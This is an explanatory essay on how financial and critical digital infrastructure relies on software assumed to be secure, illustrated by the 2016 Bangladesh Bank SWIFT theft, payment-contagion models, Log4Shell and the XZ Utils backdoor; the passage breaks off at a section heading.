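# How finance and critical digital infrastructure depend on software assumed to be secure, and how AI tests that assumption

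## How economies came to depend on software, and what they assume about its security

Modern economies use software to move money, record who owns what and run much of their public administration. A bank transfer changes entries in a few databases, and a share is an entry in a central register. The computers behind those entries belong to banks, operators of financial market infrastructure and third-party providers. Financial market infrastructure consists of the shared systems that clear, settle and record payments and trades. Third-party providers are outside companies, such as cloud firms, whose software or services an institution relies on. All three groups use open-source components, which are pieces of freely reusable code, often maintained by volunteers, that developers build into other software.

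People rely on these systems much as earlier generations relied on vaults, railways and power lines, mostly without examining them. They assume that the software is hard to attack and that somebody can repair it in time. Those assumptions became harder to defend in spring 2026, because a few AI models proved able to find unknown flaws in major operating systems and write working attacks on them. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, described a structural increase in cyber risk to that system in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), and said that "no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists".

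### From paper certificates to central records

In *IT doesn't matter, part 1* (2003), the business writer Nicholas Carr argued that information technology was becoming an ordinary business input, as the railway, the telegraph and the electric generator had before it. Each had given early adopters an advantage while it was scarce. Once every firm had it, they all still needed it but no longer made any special profit from it. Carr cited US government figures showing that information technology's share of American companies' capital spending rose from less than 5% in 1965 to nearly 50% by the end of the 1990s.

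Carr's *IT Doesn’t Matter* advised managers on budgets, and executives at Microsoft, Intel and Hewlett-Packard attacked it. They disagreed with him about whether technology could still give one company an edge over another, but the two sides largely agreed that companies depended on it. When Intel's Craig Barrett objected that computing infrastructure was critical to competitiveness, Carr replied that it was indeed essential. The article's point about risk is more relevant to security than this dispute. When a resource is essential but gives nobody an advantage, Carr wrote, "the risks it creates become more important than the advantages it provides".

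Wall Street had been forced to make the change a generation earlier. Wells (2000), in *Certificates and Computers*, describes how a share changed hands in the 1960s. The seller sent the buyer a signed and notarised paper certificate. The buyer sent it to the issuing company's transfer agent, usually a large bank, which recorded the new owner and issued a new certificate. Certificates for more than 100 shares were rare, so a purchase of 500 shares usually produced five certificates. One trade could take as many as 68 steps, and an error at any step could spoil the trade. In 1965, when five million shares a day changed hands on the New York Stock Exchange, a study for the exchange forecast ten million a day by 1975. Trading reached that level in 1967 and passed twelve million in 1968.

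In 1968, clerks could not keep up with the paperwork for stock trades. The New York Stock Exchange's *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971), a chronology for a committee of Congress, tracks the backlog through "fails to deliver", trades in which the certificates had not arrived when due. These stood at $4.13 billion at the end of 1968. From 12 June that year, the American markets closed one day a week (on Wednesdays, according to the SEC Historical Society) so that brokers could work through the paper. The markets lost 26 trading days that year. Five-day trading resumed on 2 January 1969, at four hours a day. The backlog hurt efficient firms too, because they had to wait for certificates from brokers, banks and transfer agents whose books were in disorder.

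The lasting remedy was to stop moving paper certificates. Brokers deposited them in the vault of a new Central Certificate Service, and a computer recorded each transfer by debiting one broker's account and crediting another's. The service opened on 21 June 1968 with four stocks. By mid-1971 it handled more than 75% of eligible deliveries between the exchange's member firms.

Computers were only part of the reason the crisis ended. Slower trading also helped, and the central service had operating troubles of its own until August 1969. Wells found that many brokers botched their own automation, buying machines for up to $1 million each that they did not know how to manage. Those failures, together with the fall in trading, had put nearly a sixth of the country's brokerage firms out of business by the end of 1970. The industry kept using computers even so, and in 1970 the central service delivered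 1.6 billion shares by computer entry, according to DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, the history of the service's successor. By October 1987, the industry kept one "jumbo" certificate for each company in a vault under Wall Street, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Computers Sped Trades Despite Crisis Volume*.

Very large sums now pass through such systems. T2, the euro area's system for large and urgent payments, settled 431,067 euro payments worth €1,932.8 billion on an average day in 2025, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026). At that rate, T2 settles a sum equal to the euro area's yearly output in about eight working days. In the United States, the Fedwire Funds Service settles more than $4.7 trillion a day, according to its operator, Federal Reserve Financial Services.

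Financial markets now handle too many transactions to return to paper. In 1969 the New York exchanges treated 75,000 transactions a day as an early warning of trouble in the back offices. T2S, the European platform for settling securities, averaged 922,533 a day in 2025, about twelve times as many. Paper would also slow payments down. A bank that receives money through the payment system T2 can pay it out again at once, so the same euro settles several debts in a day. With couriers and ledgers, banks would need far more cash to make the same payments. Most securities also no longer have a useful paper certificate to deliver, because the electronic entry is the record of ownership.

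On 27 February 2025, a storage component and its redundancy mechanism both failed, a combination the vendor called unprecedented. The failure took down T2, the euro area's large-value payment system, for about ten hours and T2S, Europe's securities settlement platform, for about eight. An ECB official told Reuters that the hardware had several backups (*How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown*, TimesLIVE, 2025). Staff first suspected a database fault and delayed switching to the second site while they checked. An emergency channel stayed open for "very critical payments", according to a Reuters story on Metrobank's website, while ordinary payments waited in a queue. Both systems completed the business day by midnight. No attacker was involved, and the data were intact.

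### Bridges, vaults and power lines

Carr's comparison is a poor guide to security, although it works well for economics. The reasons are easier to see when software is compared with a bridge, a vault and a power line.

Steel and cables wear out, and their owners replace them on a schedule. Computer hardware breaks down too, but code does not wear out. A line written in 1998 still does what it did then, and so does any mistake in it. But the conditions around the code change, as when someone connects an old program to the internet or attackers learn a technique its programmers had never heard of. A long record without incident is therefore weaker evidence for a program than for a bridge, because the bridge has carried its load every day, while the program may never have faced an attack.

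Software is also harder to inspect than a bridge. American federal rules require an inspection of most highway bridges at least every two years, and the inspector knows what to look for. Designers give bridges spare strength, so a slightly thin beam makes a bridge only slightly weaker. Software has no such margin, and one wrong character can let an attacker take control of the machine. Testers cannot try every input either. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but few commercial programs have one, and a proof covers only the properties its author thought to state.

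A thief has to be physically present to rob a vault, so the door is built to delay the thief until a guard arrives. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates vault doors by how long they resist skilled people with tools, from 15 minutes in the lowest class to two hours in the highest. A saboteur also has to travel to a power line to cut it, and can cut only one line at a time. Someone attacking software, however, can work from another country, and can usually get a copy of the same program and practise on it at home, unseen and with no time limit.

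Every copy of a program also has the same mistakes, so an attack that works on one installation will often work on another if local settings allow it. The ESRB notes that banks frequently run the same or very similar technology, so one flaw can expose many of them at once.

Most software licences disclaim responsibility for losses, and open-source code usually comes "as is". The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, for goods that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only private individuals. A bank that loses money through a flaw in a supplier's software must still rely mainly on its contract to recover the loss.

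The comparison so far has left out an advantage of software, which is that it can be corrected quickly at scale. A software maker can offer a correction to millions of machines within hours, while nobody can replace the same defective bolt in every bridge overnight. The ease of copying software therefore helps defenders as much as attackers. Much depends on which of them is faster, and the vocabulary of computer security is largely about this timing.

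### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a small open-source program called PayRead turns the payment files that business customers upload into instructions for a bank's payment system. Two banks, North and South, use it. PayRead sets aside space for a payment reference of 140 characters but never checks that the reference fits. A longer reference spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker could write one that makes the bank's computer run the attacker's commands. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, or flaw, which is an error in software or its design that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not intend.

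On day 0 a researcher notices the flaw. It is a *zero-day* because PayRead's maintainers do not know about it and have no fix. She shows that an overlong reference crashes the program, stops there, and reports the flaw to them privately. People who find flaws customarily give the software's maker time to respond before going public, often as much as 90 days for a severe flaw, according to the ESRB.

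On day 40, the maintainers release a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability but protects only those who install it. The flaw also receives a *CVE* number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a *CVSS* score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. The score rises when a flaw is easy to exploit, needs no special access and could do severe damage (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026, *A Mythos moment?*, Bank for International Settlements bulletin). PayRead's flaw scores 9.8, and any score of 9 or more counts as critical.

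North installs the patch on day 43. South runs PayRead inside a legacy system, which is old software that is hard to change, test or replace. South spends four weeks making sure the new version will not stop payments, and installs the patch on day 68.

Meanwhile a criminal has compared the old PayRead with the new one and found the mistake from the lines that changed. On day 50 he has a file that takes over an unpatched machine. That file is an *exploit*, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. The *exposure window* runs from the first working exploit until a given user has installed the patch. South has an exposure window of 18 days, and North has none.

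Those figures depend heavily on when the criminal has a working exploit. If he had needed one hour after the patch came out to build it, instead of ten days, North would have been exposed for almost three days and South for 28. If he had found the flaw himself and had the exploit ready on day 0, North would have been exposed for 43 days and South for 68, and neither could have patched during the first 40. The ESRB expects AI to cut the time from patch to exploit from weeks to hours.

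### What "assumed secure" means

South was not careless, because a faulty patch can stop a payment system just as an attacker can, and no bank repairs everything at once. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about ten catalogue entries for critical flaws a day in 2022–25, although any one bank uses only some of the affected products. Banks therefore rank flaws by severity, likelihood of attack and probable damage. They deal with the highest-ranked flaws quickly and leave the rest unrepaired for a while.

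A bank that treats PayRead as secure has in effect accepted a risk. Suppose the bank estimates that a serious break-in through the program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and would cause €20 million in damage. The expected loss is then €20,000 a year, and replacing PayRead would cost more. Keeping it is sensible, even though the bank hasn't established that the code is secure. If attacks become ten times more likely, the expected loss rises to €200,000 a year, and replacing the program may become the better choice. If the same flaw can bring down 200 banks on one morning, each bank's own calculation leaves out most of the harm. Many institutions have never done this calculation for components that reach them through several layers of suppliers.

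Assumptions about security extend beyond finance. In *SoK*, a survey of AI and critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) write that the security of energy, water, transport and health systems has historically depended on separated networks, stable procedures and decisions made at human speed. Finance and the digital services beneath it rely mainly on eight assumptions.

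1. Authenticated messages are genuine. A bank that receives a payment order with valid credentials carries it out without telephoning the sender. The credentials sat on guarded machines with few operators, and forgery from outside was hard. Checking by hand would also defeat the purpose of a system like T2, which on its busiest day of 2025 settled 91% of payments within 36 seconds.

2. Someone has checked widely used code. Popular programs have many users who stumble on mistakes, and some companies pay outsiders to report them. The weak point is the incentive. Whoever pays for a thorough search bears the whole cost, while every other user shares the benefit, so Aldasoro and colleagues expect firms to search too little. Each user can reasonably believe that another has done it.

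3. Failures at separate firms are separate. Most cyber incidents in finance have indeed stayed within one institution, the ESRB observes. If two banks each have a 1% chance of an outage on a given day, and the causes are unrelated, both will be down on one day in 10,000. If every outage comes from a component that they share, it is one day in 100. Engineers call that a common-mode failure, the simultaneous failure of many systems because they share a component.

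4. Serious flaws are costly to find. Discovery in commercial software has been infrequent and slow, and has needed highly skilled specialists. The black market in zero-days is some evidence for this, since people rarely pay for what they could easily find themselves. The cost held back attackers and also kept the flow of flaws small enough for banks to assess one by one.

5. There is time to patch. Private disclosure gave makers a head start, and even after publication somebody still had to turn a description into a working exploit and fit it to a particular target. South's four weeks of testing made sense on that footing.

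6. Capable attackers are few, and attacks cost more than most targets yield. States had the skill, but they mostly wanted intelligence or strategic advantage. Criminals wanted money, and months of specialist labour against a small savings bank would seldom have paid. Such a bank could be safe with mediocre defences because nobody competent had a reason to try. The ESRB goes further and says that financial stability itself relies on advanced, coordinated attacks being expensive and rarely directed at the system as a whole.

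7. The cryptography holds. Cryptography here means the mathematical methods that keep messages secret and show who sent them. Several of the most common rest on problems such as finding the prime factors of very large numbers. Mathematicians have worked on factoring in public for decades without finding a method fast enough to threaten keys of the recommended size on ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that no such method exists. The confidence comes from the long failure to find one, which is good evidence of a kind that a single discovery could overturn.

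8. Operators can restore service before harm spreads. They keep backups and second sites and rehearse the switch between them. International principles that central banks and securities regulators adopted in 2012 ask financial market infrastructures to plan for a restart within two hours and for settlement by the end of the day. T2 missed the first mark by some eight hours in February 2025 and still closed its books that night. But its operators were dealing with broken hardware and sound records. After an intrusion they would first have to find out which copies of the records the intruder had left alone.

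## The 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank: payments that trust the message

The 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank tests the assumption that an authenticated payment message is genuine. On 4 February, thieves who had broken into the central bank's computers ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out nearly $1 billion of Bangladesh's reserves. Every order carried valid authentication. The New York Fed paid $101 million before anyone intervened, and $81 million of that reached the thieves' accounts.

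### A payment as a chain of messages

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, keeps most of its dollar reserves in an account at the New York Fed. Suppose it owes $6 million to an engineering firm in Manila. It sends the New York Fed a message ordering the payment. The Fed debits Bangladesh Bank's account and, through Fedwire, credits a commercial bank in New York where the firm's own bank has an account. This commercial bank, called a correspondent bank, credits the Manila bank's account and notifies it, and the Manila bank credits the firm. Only messages have crossed the ocean, and each institution has changed its books because of a message from the one before.

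The first message travels over SWIFT, a cooperatively owned network that more than 11,000 financial institutions use. SWIFT carries instructions but holds no money. Its authentication gives the receiver good reason to believe that a message came through the named sender's SWIFT connection. It can't establish that an authorised employee wrote it, because that depends on the sender's own passwords, network and staff. Bangladesh Bank connected through Alliance Access, a program that each customer runs on its own machines.

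The receiving bank does little checking because it handles so many payments. Computers approved most of the roughly 2,000 transfer requests that reached the New York Fed each day, and employees reviewed only a few, according to *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks*, a Reuters story published by Lincoln Daily News. One official told Reuters that the computer scanners worked well against money laundering and sanctions violations but would not stop fraudulent transfers.

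### Sixteen months of preparation

*Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's affidavit supporting charges against a North Korean programmer, traces the group's first online research on Bangladeshi banks to October 2014. On 29 January 2015 the group emailed job applications to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank, with a link to a supposed résumé. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the group had installed a backdoor, a program that let them return at will, and disguised its traffic as ordinary encrypted communication.

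In May 2015, five US dollar accounts were opened in invented names at a Manila branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), each with a deposit of $500, according to Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019) in its lawsuit against RCBC. The accounts went unused for almost nine months. The intruders did not reach the machine that handled Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT messages until 29 January 2016, six days before the theft.

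Weak defences helped the thieves. Bangladesh Bank had no firewall and had networked its SWIFT computers with second-hand $10 switches, a police forensics chief said in a 2016 Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer. But the theft still took several kinds of skill. Somebody had to write malware tailored to Alliance Access that could delete records of the orders and disable the printer that made paper copies. Others had to arrange accounts in Manila and a route for the cash. The group also rehearsed by logging in briefly several times in late January and early February.

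The group spread the cost of its tools by using them on several victims. Shields links it to intrusions at banks in Vietnam, the Philippines and Africa. One failed login at Bangladesh Bank used the name of a South American currency exchange, apparently because the intruders confused two break-ins they were running at once. Sixteen months of specialist work made sense for a prize of $1 billion, and AI has since begun to lower the cost of such work.

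Whether the group had inside help is still disputed. The FBI affidavit describes outsiders who impersonated bank employees, while The New Nation (2025) reports that Bangladeshi investigators believe the hackers colluded with people in the country.

### From Thursday evening to Tuesday morning

The thieves logged into the SWIFT system at 8.36 p.m. on a Thursday, when most of the bank's staff had gone home and the working day was starting in New York. Bangladesh's weekend falls on Friday and Saturday, and New York's on Saturday and Sunday. RCBC would also be closed on Monday for the Chinese New Year.

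Almost all the first orders failed because the thieves had left out the correspondent banks. They added the missing details and resent the orders. Das and Spicer count 35 orders, all rejected at first and then resent. Bangladesh Bank counts 36, of which one was complete from the start and 34 were resent. Both counts give 35 complete orders, which Das and Spicer value at $951 million.

| What happened to the money | Orders | Value |
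|---|---|---|
| Complete orders sent to the New York Fed | 35 | $951 million |
| Stopped there | 30 | $850 million |
| Paid out | 5 | $101 million |
| Returned from Sri Lanka | 1 | $20 million |
| Paid into accounts at RCBC | 4 | $81 million |
| Later returned from the Philippines | | about $15 million |
| Never recovered | | about $66 million |

Luck was largely responsible for stopping the $850 million. The address of the RCBC branch contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The match led staff at the New York Fed to examine the orders more closely. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the orders called the outcome a "total fluke". The Fed still paid five orders. Four of them also contained the word "Jupiter", but the check came too late to stop them. The fifth, for $20 million, went to a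 bank in Sri Lanka, where employees noticed that "Foundation" was misspelled as "Fundation" in the payee's name and that the sum was unusually large. They sent the money back.

The fraudulent instructions were unusual in ways that a fraud check could have detected. In the eight months to January 2016, Bangladesh Bank had sent the New York Fed 285 payment instructions, fewer than two per working day, and none had named an individual as payee. The thieves sent dozens within hours, most of them payable to individuals. The New York Fed typically looked for unusual patterns the day after a payment. If it had held every first payment to an individual until the customer confirmed it through another channel, it would have caught all four of the RCBC orders, but it would also have delayed some honest ones. According to The Daily Star, the Fed responded that SWIFT had fully authenticated the instructions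 under the standard protocols.

New York Fed staff queried twelve of the orders at the end of Thursday, but by then it was nearly 4 a.m. on Friday in Dhaka. The official on duty that morning found that the SWIFT printer had produced nothing, assumed it was an ordinary fault and went home. His colleagues did not see the fraudulent orders until about 12.30 p.m. on Saturday. They emailed, telephoned and faxed the New York Fed, using contact details that its staff monitored only on weekdays. On Monday evening, New York time, the Fed told them that it had alerted the correspondent banks.

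By Bangladesh Bank's figures, about $22.7 million left the four RCBC accounts on the Friday, so most of the money, roughly $58 million, was still there when the branch reopened on Tuesday. Bangladesh Bank alleges in its lawsuit that RCBC's managers had placed a hold on the accounts on Friday evening and lifted it about 45 minutes later. RCBC asked the court to dismiss the suit. The money then moved to casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not cover at the time.

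A court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC in September 2025 (BSS, *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist*, 2025), but an order against a foreign bank does not guarantee payment. On 25 November 2026 the Bangladeshi police missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time, according to bdnews24.com (2026).

### What SWIFT changed

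SWIFT denied responsibility for how Bangladesh Bank had installed and run its system, but it launched a Customer Security Programme in June 2016. It published the final version of its first rulebook in April 2017, with 16 mandatory and 11 advisory controls. HSF Kramer's *SWIFT publishes mandatory controls for customers* (2017) lists the three aims as securing the local environment, limiting access, and detecting and responding to intrusions. Customers remained "primarily responsible for protecting their own environments" (PwC, 2017).

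At first, each customer had to attest to its own compliance by the end of 2017, and from January 2018 SWIFT could report those that had not to their supervisors, according to Finextra's *Swift publishes policy guidance for self-administered customer security controls*. A bank could also ask to see the attestations of the banks it dealt with, which gave it some basis for deciding how closely to check their orders. Self-attestation is weak evidence of security, and SWIFT now requires an independent assessment, although a customer's own internal assessors may carry it out.

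The 2026 rulebook has 26 mandatory controls and 6 advisory ones, Deloitte reports. It also extends beyond the walled-off zone that contains a bank's SWIFT machines to the software that automatically feeds payments into them. This is sensible because a thief who can alter a payment before it reaches the SWIFT terminal doesn't need to break into the terminal. The rules probably won't cover older connections between a bank's back office and its SWIFT systems until the 2028 version, according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*.

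These controls make a bank's terminal harder to reach, but if somebody reaches it anyway, SWIFT will still authenticate the order. A smaller change is directly relevant to the lost weekend. The New York Fed set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders, a source told Das and Spicer.

### How one bank's trouble reaches the others

The thieves wanted money from one account. An attack that stopped a large bank from sending payments could do far more damage to the financial system, even if it stole nothing.

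Suppose three banks each owe $40 million today: A must pay B, B must pay C, and C must pay A. They start with balances of $15 million, $10 million and $20 million, respectively. On a normal day this is enough, because the banks pay in instalments of $10 million and the same money goes round four times.

Now an attack leaves A able to receive payments but not to send them. B pays C one instalment of $10 million and has nothing left. C then has $30 million and pays all of it to A. A now holds all $45 million in the system but cannot use it. Only $40 million of the day's $120 million has been paid. A failed to pay $40 million, and B and C together failed to pay another $40 million, although nobody attacked them and nobody has become poorer. If B and C had kept their money as soon as A stopped sending payments, no payments would have gone through.

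Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), in *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, studied the same mechanism in the American network for large payments. Their method, which they call a pre-mortem, assumes that an attack has succeeded and estimates how far the damage would spread. In their main scenario, one of the five most active banks can still receive payments but can't send any. Other banks count as impaired when the missing money leaves their reserves unusually low. On average, the attack impaired 31% of the network, and on some days significantly more. An earlier working-paper version, last revised in 2021, put the average at 38%.

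The damage grows when other banks hoard cash, and forgone payments can then exceed two and a half times the country's daily economic output. The economists also ran a reverse stress test, which begins with a bad outcome and searches for attacks that would produce it. They found that simultaneous attacks on groups of small banks could also impair a significant part of the network. A small bank might therefore be worth attacking to cause disruption, even if it would not interest a thief.

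The 31% is an estimate of the damage from a successful attack, and the study does not estimate how likely one is. A central bank could also step in with a loan. In the example, lending $30 million to B would let both B and C pay everything they owe, leaving only A's $40 million outstanding. But the central bank would have to know what each bank owed, which could be hard to establish if an intruder had altered the records. This is one reason supervisors now press banks to plan how they would rebuild their records.

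A more recent model produces much more dramatic results but has weaker foundations. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates an attack on a company that supplies AI services to banks. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells financial-crime software to banks. The model has 60 suppliers and 220 banks, all invented. A compromised supplier can infect other suppliers that share a bank with it. It also disrupts its own customers, which pass losses to the banks that have lent to them. An attack on one of the most important suppliers disrupts an average of 128 banks at the peak and causes losses of about $1.6 trillion.

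Both figures depend on numbers that Leytes chose. At each step, a compromised supplier has a 10% chance of infecting any supplier with which it shares a bank and an 18% chance of recovering. The average supplier shares a bank with about 41 others, so the first one infects roughly 0.10 × 41 / 0.18 ≈ 23 more before it recovers. These values make rapid spread almost certain. The outbreak would tend to die out by itself only if the chance of infection were below about 0.4%, and the paper gives no measurement to show which value is realistic. The size of the losses also depends on assumed rates at which disruption at one bank causes losses at another. Even the finding that slow patching makes things worse follows partly from the equations, because the model treats recovery as patching.

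Leytes warns that none of the numbers is a forecast for a real institution. The model can help supervisors identify what to measure, above all how easily a compromise spreads from one supplier to the next. Eisenbach and colleagues also have to assume an attack, but they trace its effects through a real payment network, so their 31% figure deserves much more weight than the $1.6 trillion figure.

### An authentic message with a false instruction

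The fraudulent payment orders of February 2016 passed SWIFT's authentication, which correctly identified the system that sent them but could not show who was using it. Acting on authenticated orders without further checks is reasonable only while outsiders rarely gain control of a sender's machines and someone is likely to notice an order that is unusual for the customer.

Payments between healthy banks also depend on this trust. If other banks learned that an intruder controlled a large bank's SWIFT machines, they would have good reason to stop acting on that bank's payment orders. The bank would then be in A's position, able to receive money but not send it, even if the intruder had not yet stolen anything.

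## Log4Shell and XZ Utils: open-source code shared by almost everyone

The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank had to break into that bank's own machines, but a flaw in a popular open-source component can expose thousands of organisations at once, including many that do not know they use it. They assume that someone has checked widely used code, and two cases tested that assumption. In December 2021, a severe flaw called Log4Shell became public after eight years in a logging component called Log4j. In March 2024, an engineer discovered that somebody had hidden an entry point in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux, the open-source operating system on which many servers run.

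### Components inside components

When a bank buys software for its customer website, the supplier's programmers have written only part of it. They took the rest from elsewhere, perhaps a framework for building web pages, a library for handling dates and another for recording errors. Each of those components relies on others, which programmers call dependencies. If a programmer picks five components, each of them needs five others, and the pattern continues for four layers, the product contains up to 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 components. The programmer chose only the first five, and the bank had no part in choosing any of them. A utility that buys a system for reporting power cuts is in the same position, and its system may well share some components with the bank's website.

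Developers downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and almost 7,000 other open-source projects depended on it, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry specialists that investigated major cyber incidents. Even so, Log4j ranked only 252nd among components by downloads.

Financial supervisors can see only part of this chain. EU law requires most financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that the registers might not capture open-source components further down the chain. A volunteer project usually has no contract with the bank that uses its code, so the bank has no contract to register.

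### Log4Shell: text that ran as a command

Log4j records events in a program. When a customer mistypes a password, for example, the program may send Log4j a line of text saying that a login failed for a given username, and Log4j writes it to a file. In July 2013 a member of the public proposed a feature that let Log4j look up information elsewhere while writing an entry. The volunteers who maintained Log4j reviewed the code and accepted it.

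The feature handled text from strangers the same way as text written by the program's owner. An attacker could type a specially formed address where a username should go, and Log4j would treat it as an instruction to fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it. The attack was easy and required no password or help from a careless employee, so analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

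A security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the Log4Shell flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind Log4j, on 24 November 2021. Apache's developers work in public, so from 29 November anyone could read their discussion of the repair. They finished the corrected code on 5 December and posted a trial version the next day. On 9 December a Chinese security firm published a partly obscured picture of a working exploit. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the firm had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not confirm this. Apache released its official patch earlier than planned, on 10 December.

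By then attacks had begun. One technology company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second, equivalent to about 35 million a day. Researchers were scanning too, and defenders often could not tell them from attackers. Another firm, Akamai, estimated that about 57% of the activity it saw in the first week came from known malicious actors.

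The maintainers released a public patch 16 days after the first report. Users needed much longer to fix their systems, because they first had to find out where they had Log4j. Apache had no customer list, since anyone could download the component without telling Apache. Common scanning tools had trouble recognising Log4j inside other suppliers' products. A bank that found a copy in a purchased product often still had to wait for the supplier to issue a new version. In the meantime, it could block suspicious traffic or disconnect the machine.

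Apache followed its first patch with three more upgrades by 28 December, because researchers examined Log4j intensively once it was in the news and found further flaws. A team that had spent its first weekend installing version 2.15.0 had to start again with 2.16.0 a few days later. One US cabinet department told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had spent 33,000 hours on the response, roughly a year's work for sixteen people. This delayed other work, including repairs to other flaws.

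In July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and predicted that vulnerable copies of the Log4j library would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Old copies persist in products that nobody updates, and an organisation can reintroduce the flaw by installing an old version of other software that contains the library.

The board documented less damage than many experts had predicted. Security companies reported ransomware, hidden cryptocurrency mining and intrusions by state-backed groups, but the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. The actual damage may have been greater, because many organisations did not record whether an intruder had used Log4j, and few had to report it. The emergency response probably also prevented some attacks, so the outcome does not show that the flaw was less dangerous than its severity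 score indicated.

### XZ Utils: two years of useful work

Log4Shell was an honest mistake, but the XZ Utils case was a supply chain attack. An American counterintelligence agency, quoted in The Intercept (2024), defines such attacks as "deliberate acts directed against the supply chains of software products themselves".

Lasse Collin had designed the XZ file format with others in the 2000s and still maintained the software in his spare time. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a small, harmless improvement, then sent more over the following months. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the events that followed from public emails and code records. In April 2022 a stranger calling himself Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's work, and another, Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health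 problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand the project to someone else.

Kumar and Ens were probably invented, since many of the email addresses in the campaign appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. But the pressure worked, largely because Jia Tan really was helping. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 published a first release. The same month Jia Tan arranged to receive reports from a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs for bugs, which made the attacker one of the people users trusted to catch problems.

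On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added test files to XZ that contained a hidden malicious program. XZ already included sample files for testing, some of them deliberately damaged, and reviewers could not read such files as ordinary program text. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a package for Linux distributors, with an extra script that extracted the hidden program and built it into XZ. The script was not in the public source code, so even a careful reader of that code would not have seen how the attack started.

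Jia Tan's real target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not use XZ, but Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux had modified it to work with a system component that did. Through that link, the altered XZ would have let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Jia Tan and at least one apparent accomplice then urged Linux distributors to adopt the new version of XZ quickly.

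An engineer named Andres Freund stopped them while looking into something else. On a test version of Debian, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting faults. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login now took about 0.8 seconds, up from about 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and at first blamed Debian's packaging. He alerted Debian and other distributors on 28 March, 33 days after the first tainted release, and the public the next day. The altered versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux.

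Freund stressed that he was "*not* a security researcher". If the hidden code had run faster, he might have had no reason to look. The attack also nearly failed for an unrelated reason. In late February, a developer had proposed removing the link between XZ and the intermediate component to make the component smaller, and its maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. Servers running older versions of the component would still have had the link.

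The operation took almost 28 months between the first contribution and the tainted release, a year longer than the preparations for the attack on Bangladesh Bank. Few attackers would have been that patient, but the operation could have given access to servers at a great many organisations.

### Many users and few readers

Log4Shell and XZ Utils both show that popular open-source code is not necessarily safe. They contradict the strong form of open-source development's best-known maxim, which the programmer Eric Raymond coined in the 1990s, that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow. The reasoning behind it is that anyone may read the code, so someone will find the mistake.

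Log4j had millions of downloads, yet nobody is known to have reported the flaw between 2013 and 2021, even though speakers at the Black Hat security conference in 2016 demonstrated how attackers could abuse the kind of lookup that Log4j performed. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood that technology could have found the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers lacked the resources for one. Apache's developers thought that automated security tests would have missed it. People who download a component mostly want to use it, and those who never read the code do not add to the number of people checking it for flaws.

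Even fewer people read XZ's code. Collin and Jia Tan together made 96% of the contributions, according to a student's count on a University of Calgary course blog. The figure is rough, and contributors are not the only people who read code, but it fits the emails in which a tired Collin apologises for being behind. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) describes him as the "lone unpaid engineer" in charge. It also quotes an account of Jia Tan's first known open-source contribution, a 2021 change that replaced a safe function in a different program with a less secure one and drew no objections.

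Several people noticed symptoms of the XZ attack. Users of one Linux version reported crashes, and engineers at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, saw memory errors in early March. Jia Tan published a plausible but false explanation for those errors, then quietly changed the hidden code to stop them.

The maxim still holds in a more modest form, which is that people find problems when they look hard. Researchers discovered several more flaws in Log4j within three weeks of the first becoming public, in code that had attracted little scrutiny for years. Freund could trace a half-second delay to its source because the relevant software was open. With a closed product, he might have had to complain to the supplier and wait. Openness makes inspection possible, but somebody still has to do it. Two cases cannot show how often inspection works, because flaws that reviewers catch before release seldom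 make the news and nobody can count the backdoors that have not been found.

### Who pays for looking

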